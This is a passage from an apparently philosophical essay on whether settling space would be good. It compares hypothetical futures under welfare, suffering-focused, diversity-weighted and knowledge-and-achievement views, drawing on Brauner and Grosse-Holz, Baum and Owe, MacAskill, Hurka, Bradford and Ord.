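Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settlement probably has positive expected value on most theories based on welfare. They first imagined today's humans and animals spread across space. In their model, total welfare was positive if they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative if they used the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more relative weight. They found this method inconclusive, so they turned to what future agents would want.

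Some argue that future agents may share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or may care about things that don't matter to us, but are very unlikely to want the very things we think are bad. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, has no particular aversion to happy people. They therefore expect far more agents to create happiness on purpose than misery. Minds designed for happiness might also produce much more happiness per unit of resources than minds designed for work would produce suffering.

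Suppose settlers use 10% of their resources for minds with a welfare of 2 and the other 90% for workers with a welfare of −0.1. Each unit of resources then produces an average of 0.2 units of happiness and 0.09 of suffering, so the outcome is good on the total view. It becomes bad if a unit of suffering counts more than about 2.2 times as much as a unit of happiness. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settlement has negative expected value on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering, at least if the universe would otherwise stay empty.

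Anthis thinks Brauner and Grosse-Holz overlook many of the relevant arguments. Corporations and governments may not do what the people in them intend. The minds most likely to suffer may be small and powerless, and happiness may be harder to produce than suffering. Factory farming shows how difficult it is to infer the future from people's intentions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat the animals' suffering as a side effect of the desire for meat, but Anthis points out that one could also call it intentional, since people can end it and choose not to.

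Anthis scored the arguments on both sides and combined his scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These figures show how his own judgements add up under different methods, not the probability of a good or bad future. He urges readers to be very sceptical of them.

The optimistic case is most convincing if agents who want to create happiness keep a substantial share of the resources. In the rapacious future there are no such agents. Almost nobody wants the settlers to suffer, but that is little evidence that they don't suffer.

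Brauner and Grosse-Holz think there is fairly little value in leaving the decision about space settlement to wiser descendants, who could stop it if it seemed likely to go badly. In a model where the value of the future would probably lie between −0.9 and 0.9, this option added only 0.07. Agents good enough to stop would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, while indifferent or malicious ones wouldn't stop. Anthis adds that nobody could easily shut down a civilisation that was already spreading through self-replicating probes.

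In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) doubts we can predict even whether the distant future will be good or bad on balance. He cites research in which the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell close to chance about five years ahead. Common estimates of the future's value, by contrast, assume that people will have good lives for at least 100 million years. He argues that the general principles behind human behaviour may also stop holding at some point. If so, the optimistic argument about what future agents will want is weaker than it appears.

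### The objection that life should end

The main objection to strongly suffering-focused views is that they may favour ending all life. Under classical negative utilitarianism, we should minimise suffering, so we should immediately end all sentient life if we can. A threshold view seems to have a similar implication, because in a large enough future someone will almost certainly have a terrible life.

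If a view only gives suffering extra weight, a future can still be better than nothing when suffering is rare enough. For example, if everyone has a wellbeing of either 1 or −1 and suffering counts 100 times as much, the future is better than nothing as long as fewer than one person in 101 suffers. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, starts from a weakly suffering-focused view and concludes only that we should make settlement as safe as possible.

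Mogensen gives two reasons why the objection is weaker against a threshold view than against classical negative utilitarianism. First, the threshold could be so low that we can't be sure anyone will ever fall below it. Second, a threshold view is only a theory of how good outcomes are, and we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how good the resulting population is. He still expects many people to find the view's judgement about extinction unacceptable.

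Defenders can add that the total view also sometimes favours killing everyone, if happier beings would replace them, as in Baum and Owe's Difficult Question. People who accept the total view but reject the killing usually appeal to a right not to be killed, and someone who thinks an empty universe would be best can appeal to the same right.

If humans go extinct, others might still settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that these could be aliens or another species that evolves on Earth. They think such settlers would probably share fewer of our values than our descendants would. Someone who expects human settlement to go badly might therefore expect settlement by others to be worse.

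Tomasik, whose main aim is to reduce suffering, advises against fighting space settlement. He thinks someone would go ahead regardless, and that a hostile campaign would turn people against the cause. He would rather let supporters settle space if they agree to safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife or running simulations that contain suffering. This offers a good chance of preventing some of the suffering, while fighting settlement offers a tiny chance of preventing all of it. But his reasoning assumes that settlement would be very hard to stop, so it would not apply to someone who could stop it easily.

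## The value of diversity

The uniform future contains no suffering, and everyone in it is twice as well off as anyone in the flourishing future. On the total view, it is clearly better. Many people still feel that something is wrong with filling 98 regions of space with one very happy kind of life. If they are right, variety has a value that sums and averages of well-being leave out.

### What there could be more kinds of

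Settlers could differ in the design of their minds, their ways of life, their values, their experiences, or their survival strategies. Diversity in one of these doesn't guarantee diversity in the others. For example, a thousand species might all spend their time mining, and one species might have many cultures. Settlers racing for territory could develop 50 strategies for claiming a galaxy yet all have the same kind of experience, or no experience at all.

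Diversity of values is the hardest kind to welcome. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) points out that anyone confident in their own moral views will think that people who disagree are pursuing worse ends. A universe with every possible set of values would include settlers who enjoy cruelty.

Baum and Owe argue that people who value diversity usually mean different types of thing, such as species or cultures, and not different amounts of health or wealth. Making some people in the flourishing future miserable would add no diversity of that sort. They are replying to some critics, who object that a healthy, wealthy population becomes more diverse if a few of its members fall ill or lose their money.

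Diversity can also be useful, because if every settler has the same design, one flaw could kill them all. On the total view, however, diversity reduces the expected loss only if survivors can learn from the failure or resettle the empty regions. Suppose neither is possible, and each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. A civilisation with one design has a 1% chance of losing everything, and a civilisation with 100 designs loses one of them on average, so the expected loss is 1% in both cases.

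Colonies that live in different ways can also learn from one another and copy what works best. This benefit ends when there is nothing useful left to discover, and colonies too far apart to exchange messages never get it. Suppose the settlers already know everything worth knowing and face no dangers. Someone who would still give up some happiness to have 100 kinds of life instead of one values variety for its own sake.

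### Valuing variety for its own sake

Baum and Owe trace the idea back at least to the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. He observed that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels aren't necessarily better than an angel and a stone.

To test whether diversity is valuable in itself, Baum and Owe imagine that the universe is about to be destroyed and that humanity can save three objects in a space capsule. It can choose from blarghs, criftulas and dombits, and people know only that these three kinds of object differ from one another. Baum and Owe would save one of each, and would still hope for that mix if chance decided what went into the capsule. Since nobody will ever use or see the objects, Baum and Owe conclude that at least some diversity is valuable in itself.

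The experiment relies on intuition, as Baum and Owe acknowledge. Someone who feels nothing about blarghs has no reason to accept the conclusion. Even a preference for one of each may be influenced by how useful variety normally is.

Baum and Owe also doubt that diversity matters much. They imagine a genie that can arrange all the matter in the universe in the best possible way, which might mean repeating one very happy pattern everywhere. One would use diversity only to break ties between otherwise equally good arrangements, while the other would give up a little well-being for it.

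A small weight on diversity would leave the uniform future ranked first. If each kind of life adds a fixed bonus to total well-being, the flourishing future ranks above the uniform one only when the bonus is above 0.89 per kind, slightly more than the combined well-being of everyone of that kind.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives novelty far more weight. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future shaped by all human values but one could still be nearly worthless. For example, a mind with every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might fill everything within its reach with a single, highly optimised experience, repeated forever.

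But people usually dislike repetition within their own lives. In the uniform future, each copy could live a long and varied life without noticing that distant strangers were living the same one. Yudkowsky's example therefore needs a further argument to show that repetition across many lives is also bad.

MacAskill argues for valuing diversity in *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from the research group Forethought that presents ideas from his work with Tarsney. He thinks most people with an extremely long life ahead of them would choose many wonderful experiences over endlessly reliving the best one, even if they could never get bored. He suggests judging an outcome as if you were going to live every life in it. From this point of view, a universe of copies looks like one extremely repetitive life. A critic can reply that nobody lives all those lives, and that the exercise is meant to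 make us impartial between people, not to treat them as one person.

MacAskill also imagines a moment more wonderful than anything anyone has yet felt, but slightly less good than another moment that would take the same resources. Settlers who maximised well-being would produce only the better moment, again and again, and he considers it a tremendous loss that nobody would ever experience the first.

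In the forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety*, the author finds it hard to care much more about 100 identical copies of our universe than about one, but would care much more about 100 equally good universes that differed in interesting ways. This example is weaker evidence that variety has value, because someone who thinks exact copies share a single experience would agree without valuing variety. A better test would use lives that are very similar but not identical.

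### Whether the parts have to fit together

Some philosophers think variety is valuable only when it is unified. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a thing's intrinsic value depends on its degree of organic unity, which increases with the diversity of its parts and with how closely they form a whole. A good painting has more organic unity than a blank canvas or a random mess of colours. By this standard, the uniform future has too little diversity, and the flourishing future may have too little unity because most of its galaxies will eventually lose contact with one another.

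The novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon set a similar condition when he argued for settling the planets. In *Interplanetary Man?*, a lecture to the British Interplanetary Society, Stapledon (1948) rejected luxury and power as reasons to go. He hoped instead that people would create new human species suited to other worlds, such as a four-legged human for the giant planets, with two or three trunks in place of hands. Each species would understand the universe in ways that people on Earth can't yet conceive, and all would gain by sharing what they had learnt. He thought the more diverse they were the better, as long as they had enough imagination to understand one another's points of view.

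Stapledon wanted intelligent species to share the same ultimate values. He thought that any sufficiently developed mind would recognise the same highest good, a life of clear awareness, love and creative action. Crawford (2012), in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, calls this little more than an assertion. He thinks intelligent species that evolved separately might be too different to deal with each other constructively, though species descended from humans might find it easier.

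Crawford also questions whether the worlds need to be in contact. Stapledon's final aim was for the universe to become aware of itself through the minds in it, and Crawford thinks the number of civilisations may matter more for this than the links between them. He expects long-lived civilisations could form a community across a galaxy, and perhaps a group of galaxies like our Local Group, but probably not across anything larger unless signals can travel faster than light. But if separate communities each have value, a civilisation could keep adding new ones as far as its probes could reach.

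### Two ways of measuring diversity

Some measures of diversity depend on how different the kinds are. Baum and Owe think it is better to save a rodent and a frog than a rodent and a marsupial, because rodents and marsupials are more alike. The economist Martin Weitzman developed a measure of this sort in *On Diversity* (1992). For a set of kinds *S*, it is

*V*(*S*) = the largest value, over all kinds *i* in *S*, of *V*(*S* without *i*) + *d*(*i*, *S* without *i*),

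where *d* is the distance from *i* to the most similar kind among the others. In practice, this means starting with one kind and adding the rest one at a time. Each new kind adds its distance from the nearest kind already in the set, and the order is whichever gives the largest total.

Suppose rodents and marsupials are 1 unit apart, and frogs are 3 units from both. If one kind alone scores 0, rodents and marsupials together score 1, rodents and frogs score 3, and all three score 4. Losing the marsupials would lower the full score by 1, and losing the frogs would lower it by 3.

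If all the kinds of life in the flourishing and restrained futures are 1 unit apart, the flourishing future scores 99, the restrained future 9 and the uniform future 0. A rapacious future with 50 kinds only 0.1 apart scores 4.9, so it is less diverse than the restrained future despite having five times as many kinds.

Weitzman's measure doesn't depend on how many members each kind has or how well they live. A civilisation confined to one region could score as high as the flourishing future by keeping one member of each of its 100 kinds. A measure of a future's value must also include the settlers' welfare.

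Another approach counts welfare but gives less weight to each additional life of the same kind. One simple version is

value = sum over kinds of (welfare × √population).

Making a kind four times as numerous then only doubles its value. If a population of *N* is divided equally among *K* kinds, all with welfare *w*, the formula becomes *w* × √(*N* × *K*). The test futures have these values:

| Future | Total view | Square-root measure |
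|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 88.2 | 93.9 |
| Uniform | 176.4 | 18.8 |
| Restrained | 1 | 3.2 |
| Rapacious, *w* = +0.5, one kind | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Rapacious, *w* = +0.5, 50 kinds | 2.5 | 7.9 |

The square-root measure reverses the total view's ranking of the flourishing and uniform futures. Under this measure, the uniform future would be as valuable as the flourishing one if its people had a welfare of 10 instead of 2, or if they were of 25 different kinds.

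The choice of the square root is arbitrary, but raising each kind's population to any power below about 0.85 also puts the flourishing future ahead. A power closer to 1 gives almost the same answer as the total view and leaves the uniform future ahead.

Whether the rapacious future is better than the restrained one depends on how varied its agents are. At *w* = +0.5, it is better with more than eight kinds of agent and worse with fewer.

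### Whether rapacious settlers would be varied

In Hanson's race, few kinds of coloniser would remain at the frontier if one design suited the race best. Probes that fly directly to every galaxy would largely avoid the race, but they may all be copies of the original design, and error correction would help keep them alike.

Competition could also preserve diversity if no strategy beats all the others. Suppose some settlers raid, some guard what they have, and some put everything into growth. Raiders defeat growers, guards defeat raiders, and growers outgrow guards because they build no weapons. All three might survive, or each might dominate for a time, through the frequency-dependent selection that Millidge describes in plankton. New strategies could also keep appearing, as they do in ecosystems.

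Groups that exist at different times would still count as several kinds, because the population figures are totals over a whole future. A rapacious civilisation might look uniform in any century and still produce 50 kinds over a billion years.

These contests occur only where settlers meet often, so variety is more likely in the settled interior than at the frontier. If the first colonists to stay put have fairly arbitrary traits, as Hanson expects, interior regions could also differ from the start. But rapacious agents would leave far fewer resources to support whatever variety develops.

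Agents with different strategies may not differ in the way that matters. Raiders, guards and growers could have very different weapons and still experience little except constant work. If only kinds of experience matter, these agents might all count as one kind, and the rapacious future would be worth 1.1 instead of 7.9.

If the agents feel nothing, the square-root measure gives the rapacious future a value of zero, however many kinds of agent it contains. Baum and Owe would disagree, because they think even a mixed collection of cups, balls and shoes has some value that a collection of identical objects lacks. On their view, 50 kinds of unconscious machine would be better than one, though perhaps only slightly.

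### Theories on which repeated value runs out

Under the square-root measure, enough copies can still outweigh any amount of variety. The uniform future would overtake the flourishing one if it had 25 times as many people. The repugnant conclusion also returns, because enough barely happy lives, even all of one kind, would be better than the flourishing future. Capping the value of each kind would prevent this, and MacAskill and Tarsney's saturation view does something similar.

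The Forethought draft first shows why most theories of well-being favour copies. It relies on two principles:

- **Pareto:** if the same people exist in two outcomes, and some are better off in one while nobody is worse off, that outcome is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two outcomes have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose everyone in a varied population has a good life, though some lives are better than others. By Pareto, raising everyone to the level of the best-off person improves the outcome. A population of copies of the best-off person has the same levels of welfare as this improved population, so by Anonymity the two are equally good. The population of copies is therefore better than the original varied one. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to restrict at least one of the principles. MacAskill restricts both to comparisons in which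 the types of life or experience stay the same.

He pictures all possible types of experience as points on a colour wheel, with similar types close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and those nearby. More experiences of the same type make that area brighter, but by less and less, and its brightness has a limit. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones:

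*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*<sup>+</sup>(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*<sup>−</sup>(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*),

where *I*<sup>+</sup>(*s*) = Σ *f*(*u<sub>i</sub>*) × *σ*(*t<sub>i</sub>*, *s*), summed over all good experiences.

- *s* is a point in the space of types, and *μ* measures the size of each part of that space.
- *t<sub>i</sub>* is the type of experience *i*, and *u<sub>i</sub>* is its welfare. The function *f* turns welfare into light, and in the simplest version it leaves the number unchanged.
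- *σ* is the share of an experience's light that reaches *s*. It is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 beyond a certain distance, which can be greater for better experiences.
- *I*<sup>−</sup>(*s*) is the corresponding sum for bad experiences, using the size of their negative welfare.
- *φ* turns light into brightness. It rises from 0 towards 1, more and more slowly.
- *C*(*s*) is the most value that point *s* can contribute. Its total over the whole space is finite, so there is a limit to how good or bad a world can be.

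A simplified version has nine types in a three-by-three grid. Each experience of a type in the outer eight cells spreads its welfare as light, equally over its own cell and all the cells touching it. A cell with *x* units of light adds *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1) to the total value. An experience with a welfare of 4 in one corner gives 1 unit of light to each of four cells, for a total value of 2. An exact copy raises the total to about 2.67. An equally good experience in the opposite corner raises it to about 3.67, because only the centre cell gets light from both. The value of any number of copies of one type stays below 6, while a varied population can approach 9.

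The full theory adds two conditions. No type can light up the whole space, and experiences that are barely good can never add up to as much value as better ones can. The second condition blocks the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill defends it partly on independent grounds, arguing that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't exist in a barely pleasant form. But he also defends it because it gives plausible results, so someone who doesn't find the repugnant conclusion repugnant has less reason to accept the condition.

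A reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned the need for any limit on the total value of similar lives, since a logarithmic function would also make each extra copy count for less. The reader thought an impartial observer would welcome a new happy person however many similar people there already were. But without a limit, enough barely happy lives could again outweigh a flourishing population.

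The saturation view can rank the uniform future above the flourishing one. MacAskill prefers a version in which value adds up almost as on the total view until the number of near-copies is very large. In one of his examples, the halfway point for a single type is about 10<sup>36</sup> copies. A uniform future with far fewer copies than that would still rank first because it is happier. But Newberry's estimate of 10<sup>45</sup> digital lives in the Milky Way suggests that a single galaxy could contain enough copies to pass the halfway point.

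### Where counting kinds goes wrong

Any measure that counts kinds of lives needs a rule for when two lives differ enough to count as different kinds. If the people in the uniform future were divided into 100 groups that differed only in their serial numbers, and each group counted as a kind, that future's value on the square-root measure would rise from 18.8 to 187.8, twice the value of the flourishing future.

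Distance-based measures avoid this because tiny differences add very little. But somebody still has to decide the distances, and a difference in language might seem large to one person and trivial to another. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill accepts that moral judgement may have to settle which variety is worth having. If so, the theory can help us organise our judgements about variety, but we can't use it to prove wrong someone who doesn't share them.

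Adding a bonus for variety to total well-being can make a universe of pure misery count as good. If each kind of life adds 0.1, a rapacious future with 50 kinds of agent at *w* = −0.5 would have a total of −2.5 and a bonus of 5. Under the square-root measure, variety makes misery worse, as the value falls from −1.1 with one kind to −7.9 with 50. This fits better with Baum and Owe's tentative view that it is less bad for three people to suffer the same kind of excruciating pain than for each to suffer a different kind. MacAskill also thinks a varied hell would be worse than a uniform one, though he finds this intuition less clear than the one about good lives.

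But if variety makes misery worse, more misery of the same kind counts for less. When the number of sufferers of one kind doubles from 5 to 10 units, the square-root measure counts the second 5 units for only 41% as much as the first, although they suffer just as much. Under the saturation view, once there is enough suffering of one type, one barely good life can outweigh a vast amount more of it. MacAskill could avoid this by letting suffering add up without limit, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. He considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

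*The Reified Referent* is a reply to MacAskill by someone who cares more about reducing suffering than increasing happiness. It raises the more practical worry that valuing variety could encourage people to widen the range of good and bad experiences, at the expense of stability and perhaps tranquillity.

Distant populations create difficulties even when everyone is happy. Suppose 10,000 units of people like those in the uniform future already live in galaxies we can never reach. Under the square-root measure, the settlers' 88.2 units would then add 0.9 in value instead of 18.8. That is less than the restrained future's 3.2, if the kinds of life in the restrained future exist nowhere else. Yet neither population would know about the other, and the settlers would be exactly as happy as before.

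MacAskill replies that each experience should affect the value of only a tiny share of the possible types of experience, so distant aliens would affect the value of our experiences only if theirs were very similar. If trillions of perfect copies of an ancient Egyptian society had already existed, he would find it natural to prefer creating something new. In an infinite universe, every type of experience might already exist in unlimited numbers, in which case settlers could add no value. To avoid this, he suggests counting each further good experience as an infinitely small improvement.

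Settlers in different regions could also choose the same kind of life by accident, because most would be too far apart to compare plans. If each of 98 regions chose one kind of life at random from a list of 100, about 63 kinds would exist. With 0.9 units of people in each region, all at a welfare of 1, the value under the square-root measure would average about 72. Assigning a different kind to each region before the probes left would raise this to 93, if the settlers kept to the plan.

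## The value of technological advancement

"Technological advancement" can mean the level of technology a civilisation reaches, the process of improving it, the knowledge behind it, or the achievement of those who improve it. The flourishing, uniform and rapacious civilisations all reach the highest possible level, and only the restrained one does not, so someone who values the level for its own sake seems to have no way to choose between the first three. Those three may still differ in the other senses, because a colony that builds its machines from a stored design has a high level of technology even if it has never improved anything and doesn't understand how the machines work.

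Philosophers' lists of things with final value often include knowledge, and some include achievement, but technology is hard to find on them. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, quotes a 1968 list in which Roderick Chisholm summed up Western thinking on the subject. It includes knowledge but not achievement. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Best Things in Life*, Thomas Hurka lists pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship. William Frankena's much longer list, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also includes power, which is perhaps the closest item on any of these three lists to a level of technology.

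### Level and process

A level of technology doesn't add up across space. A hundred galaxies with the best possible engines have the same level as one galaxy with them. If the restrained future also reached the limit, all four test futures would tie, and a universe where perfect machines stood idle with nobody left to use them would tie with them. Multiplying the level by the number of regions that have it would put the rapacious future first, with 100 regions against 98, only because it had spread further.

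The process of improvement is little better as a measure of value. Suppose technology rises from 10 to 100 on some scale. The improvement is 90 whether it takes a thousand years or a million, so counting the amount of improvement gives the same ranking as counting the level. Counting the years spent improving favours slow progress, and might rank the restrained future first, because a civilisation that never reaches the limit can keep approaching it. But this would also be a reason to delay useful inventions, which few supporters of progress would accept.

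Technological advancement ends when there is nothing left to improve. Hanson's model assumes that technology has already stopped improving, so his racing colonists would create no value by advancing it, however fast they went.

### What the settlers know

Hurka (2024) treats knowledge and achievement as goods that make a life better apart from any pleasure they cause or any desire for them. Perfectionists like him think a good life consists in developing and exercising certain capacities, above all rationality. They usually have human capacities in mind, so they have to say how the theory applies to machines. If each being does well by exercising whatever is characteristic of its own kind, a machine built to spread would live well by spreading. Hurka can avoid this conclusion, because he doesn't think rational powers matter just because they set humans apart from other animals. A machine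 with those powers could presumably have knowledge and achievement too.

Knowing a fundamental law of physics is worth much more than knowing the number of blades of grass on a lawn, which is worth hardly anything. Hurka explains such differences by two kinds of generality. A truth is more general in itself if it covers more objects, times and places. He thinks the value of this kind of generality must level off as it increases, since otherwise one law would be worth implausibly more than any particular fact. A truth is also more general in relation to a person's other knowledge if she has used it to explain more of what she knows.

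Hurka illustrates the second kind with a deliberately simple model. Each truth a person knows is worth 1 unit, plus 1 more for every other truth she has used it to explain. Seven unconnected truths are worth 7. If one of them explains the other six, the total is 13. If one explains two others, and each of those explains two more, the top truth is worth 7, the middle two are worth 3 each and the bottom four are worth 1 each, for a total of 17. Hurka adds that explaining varied truths is better than explaining similar ones.

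All three fast civilisations presumably know the physics they need to build the best machines, so they differ mainly in what they learn about the places they settle. A rapacious agent surveys a planet for fuel and building material. Agents who stay longer can work out how the planet formed and whether anything ever lived there, and connect what they find. Even a narrow subject can reward this kind of study. Hurka recalls biologists who could explain a great deal about a pond near Toronto and seemed to know how water temperature affected each species in it.

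Burning a planet also destroys evidence that could answer questions nobody has thought of yet. The agents could record the evidence first, since a record takes up far fewer resources than a planet, but racers have little reason to record anything that won't make them faster. The loss would be smaller if Hanson is right that racers leave most starlight and stellar mass alone, because later settlers could study what remained.

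The ranking also depends on whether a truth counts once for each person who knows it or only once for the whole civilisation. Hurka is interested in what makes a person's life better, which implies counting it for each person. The rapacious future then has only 5 units of population whose knowledge counts, against 88.2 in the flourishing and uniform futures. If each truth counts only once, population size matters much less, and a rapacious civilisation that recorded everything before burning it could rank slightly higher because it would have seen two more regions.

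### Achievement and repetition

Hurka's account of achievement is close to his account of knowledge. In *Event Summary*, Moore (2024) explains that Hurka defines an achievement as the successful realisation of an intention, where the agent's competence explains the success. Achievements are more valuable when the goal covers more people, times and places, and when reaching it requires achieving more subsidiary goals. Whether the goal is good makes no difference to the value of realising it as an achievement. Moore notes that realising an evil goal could therefore be as great an achievement as realising a good one, although its effects and the motive behind it would still count against it.

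Settling the reachable universe is about the largest goal anyone could have, so the rapacious settlers would do very well if extent were all that mattered. But their work is repetitive. They land, mine, build and launch, and then their descendants do the same somewhere else. Hurka argues that repetitive means add little to an achievement. An assembly-line worker may make thousands of movements to earn a day's pay, but the work isn't much of an achievement because the movements are nearly all the same.

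In his simple model, a goal reached by six different means is worth 7, and each of the means is worth 1, for a total of 13. If all six means are of the same kind and only the number of kinds adds to the goal's value, the goal is worth 2 and the total falls to 8. If repeated successes also counted for less in themselves, a billion identical landings would add very little. Flourishing settlers who used their galaxies for many different projects would do better, even if no single project was as large.

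People who died long before settlement was complete might also deserve credit for it. Hurka imagines someone who works to preserve Venice and succeeds only after her death. Her work was still an achievement because it helped to save the city. Likewise, designers who launched probes from Earth to build flourishing societies would have achieved an enormous amount if the probes did so billions of years later. If the probes became rapacious instead, the designers would have failed, and the spread itself would not be their achievement, at least if they had wanted it only as a means to those societies.

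Chance makes it harder to say what the racers have achieved. At Hanson's stable frontier, a colony might launch 100,000 seeds, of which only one survives on average. If the seeds are identical and dust destroys them at random, the survivor owes its success to luck rather than greater competence. The colony has a better claim to an achievement, because launching so many seeds gave it about a 63% chance that at least one would survive. Hurka thinks competent attempts that fail also have some value, perhaps half that of a success. A frontier full of failed launches could then contain a good deal of value, provided someone competently intended each one to succeed.

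### Whether easy tasks count

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, has a different theory, which defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product may be worthless. Being at the top of Mount Everest has no value in itself, but climbing there is a great achievement, and reaching the top by helicopter isn't. Bradford is also a perfectionist, and she adds the will to the capacities worth exercising. Difficult activities exercise the will, and doing them competently exercises reason.

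She measures difficulty by effort, so the same task can be an achievement for one person and not for another. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement for most people, but it may be for someone with one arm. On this view, better technology can destroy opportunities for achievement, as helicopters do for climbers. If artificial agents could settle a galaxy as easily as a person ties a shoelace, settling it would not be an achievement for them.

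Critics doubt that value depends so much on effort. Bradford herself describes a virtuoso violinist who effortlessly gives a flawless performance of a piece that few others can play. Her view implies that the performance has no value as an achievement, although his years of training may have had a lot. Hurka thinks the performance is plainly valuable. He also argues that her view makes it hard to see why anyone should improve a skill. Greater skill lets a person do the same things with less effort, or more complex things with the same effort, and on her view neither would make what the person does more valuable.

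Bradford can say that the performance is difficult in general, because most violinists would need great effort to give it. But a review of her book *Achievement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the case of a poet who writes superb poems in bursts of inspiration, without effort or even much practice. If the value comes from actually exercising the will, the effort other people would have needed doesn't give the poet's work that value. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) proposes a broader perfectionist theory, on which an activity can be an achievement because it fully exercises any of a range of capacities. On this theory, settling a galaxy easily but with great ingenuity could be an achievement.

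If effort is what matters, the rapacious future might do surprisingly well, because racers with evenly matched rivals can't relax, while settlers with the best technology and no rivals might find everything easy. But effort in Bradford's sense means exercising the will, however much energy an agent uses. Burning a galaxy doesn't exercise the will any more than running a helicopter's engine does, and a machine with no experiences may not have a will.

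Settlers in the flourishing future could also set themselves difficult tasks. Bradford points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better, and takes this as evidence that they value doing difficult things for their own sake. Settlers with perfect machines could still climb mountains on foot or play games at the limit of their ability, but they could not invent anything new once technology was complete. All three fast civilisations would have had inventors before then, and the race would not add any more.

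### Bringing progress forward

Even if technology is valuable only for what it makes possible, reaching it sooner might seem clearly good. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, shows that this depends on how the future ends. He draws the value humanity produces at each moment as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. An advancement moves every later stage forward by the same amount. Let *v*<sub>0</sub> be the value produced each year now, *v<sub>τ</sub>* the value produced each year at the end, and *δt* the number of years gained. The total then changes by about:

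- (*v<sub>τ</sub>* − *v*<sub>0</sub>) × *δt* if the end date stays the same
- −*v*<sub>0</sub> × *δt* if the end also comes *δt* years sooner

When the end date is fixed, humanity skips a year like the present but gets another year like its final one in return. It gets no extra year if the end also comes earlier. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

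Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now and will produce 10 a year at the end. Advancing everything by one year adds 9 units if the end date is fixed, and loses 1 unit if the end also comes a year earlier. If the probability of a fixed end is *p*, the expected gain is 9*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 10%. The length of the future doesn't affect this gain unless it changes those yearly values, but the value of surviving grows with the length of the future. If most of the next million years were worth 10 units each, raising the chance of survival by one part in a million would add about 10 units, slightly more than a year's advance with a fixed end.

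In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord gives examples of both kinds of ending. An asteroid or the death of the Sun would come at the same time however fast progress was, but nuclear war or running out of resources too early could come sooner if progress did. In the test futures, the flourishing civilisation may last until its stars burn out, while the rapacious one may end when it has burnt everything it can reach. Faster progress would then give the flourishing settlers an extra year at their best, but would only bring the rapacious settlers to their end sooner. If life in the rapacious future is bad, an earlier end may be an improvement.

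A permanent increase in the speed of progress is riskier than a single advance. If everything happened 1% faster, including the end, humanity would go through the same stages but spend less time in each, and would lose about 1% of the value of its whole future. If the end date were fixed, the faster pace would help only if the final years were better than the average year.

Settlement affects how much better the final years could be. If each new galaxy keeps producing value for as long as people live there, the value produced each year grows with the volume settled, and so with the cube of the time since departure. If settlers use up a fixed stock of resources soon after arriving, yearly value grows only with the area of the frontier, and so with the square of that time. Doubling the time then multiplies yearly value by four instead of eight. Ord also allows for settlers who store resources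 and use them much later. An earlier start helps them mainly by letting them collect resources from galaxies that would be out of reach if they left later.

Ord's method applies only if the values of different periods can be added together. This fits the total view and can include knowledge and achievement, but it excludes an average over everyone who ever lives. It also excludes the square-root measure of variety, on which a life adds less if people in another century have already lived in the same way. Ord doesn't discount value merely for coming later. Someone who did might welcome an advance even if it shortened the future.

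Ord stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He suggests finding out more about how progress affects the end of humanity, or advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others. It might be good to bring forward moral and institutional progress, even if it would be better to delay some weapons.

### Stagnation at home

In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, Crawford (2015) gives a reason to value settlement for the sake of knowledge. He starts from the political philosopher Francis Fukuyama's idea of the "end of history". Fukuyama expected a politically unified world to be peaceful but dull, with nothing left to inspire art or philosophy. Crawford wants a civilisation to be both peaceful and intellectually alive, and thinks travel to the stars may be the only way for it to remain both.

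Crawford's argument relies on the philosopher John Locke's claim that all our ideas come from what we perceive and from reflecting on it. Crawford infers that people can't imagine anything genuinely new and have to discover it instead. He combines this with Karl Popper's account of how knowledge grows, in which people create theories and works of art that then give them new problems to think about. Crawford argues that this growth would eventually stop without new observations of the physical world. He concludes that only interstellar exploration can prevent stagnation permanently, because even the whole Solar System would eventually have nothing new left to observe.

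The argument is strongest for the sciences that study particular places. Crawford cites the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who argues that telescopes may never reveal whether some distant planets have life. A gas in the atmosphere could come from living things or from the rocks, and determining which may require geological knowledge that only a visit can provide.

The argument that we need new places to avoid stagnation is weaker for art and mathematics. Composers have written new music for centuries with much the same set of notes, and mathematicians can find new theorems without going to another planet. Locke's claim is about the simplest ideas, and people can combine a limited number of those in an enormous number of ways. The reachable universe is also finite, so if a limited supply of new places leads to stagnation, settling all of it would only delay that stagnation.

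Crawford's argument also supports exploration more directly than settlement. A civilisation could send small probes to study other stars and report back, leaving everything else undisturbed. Such probes would let the restrained civilisation in the test futures keep learning while its population stayed at home. The rapacious settlers might study new places the least carefully, even though they would see the most of them.

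### Knowledge that can't come home

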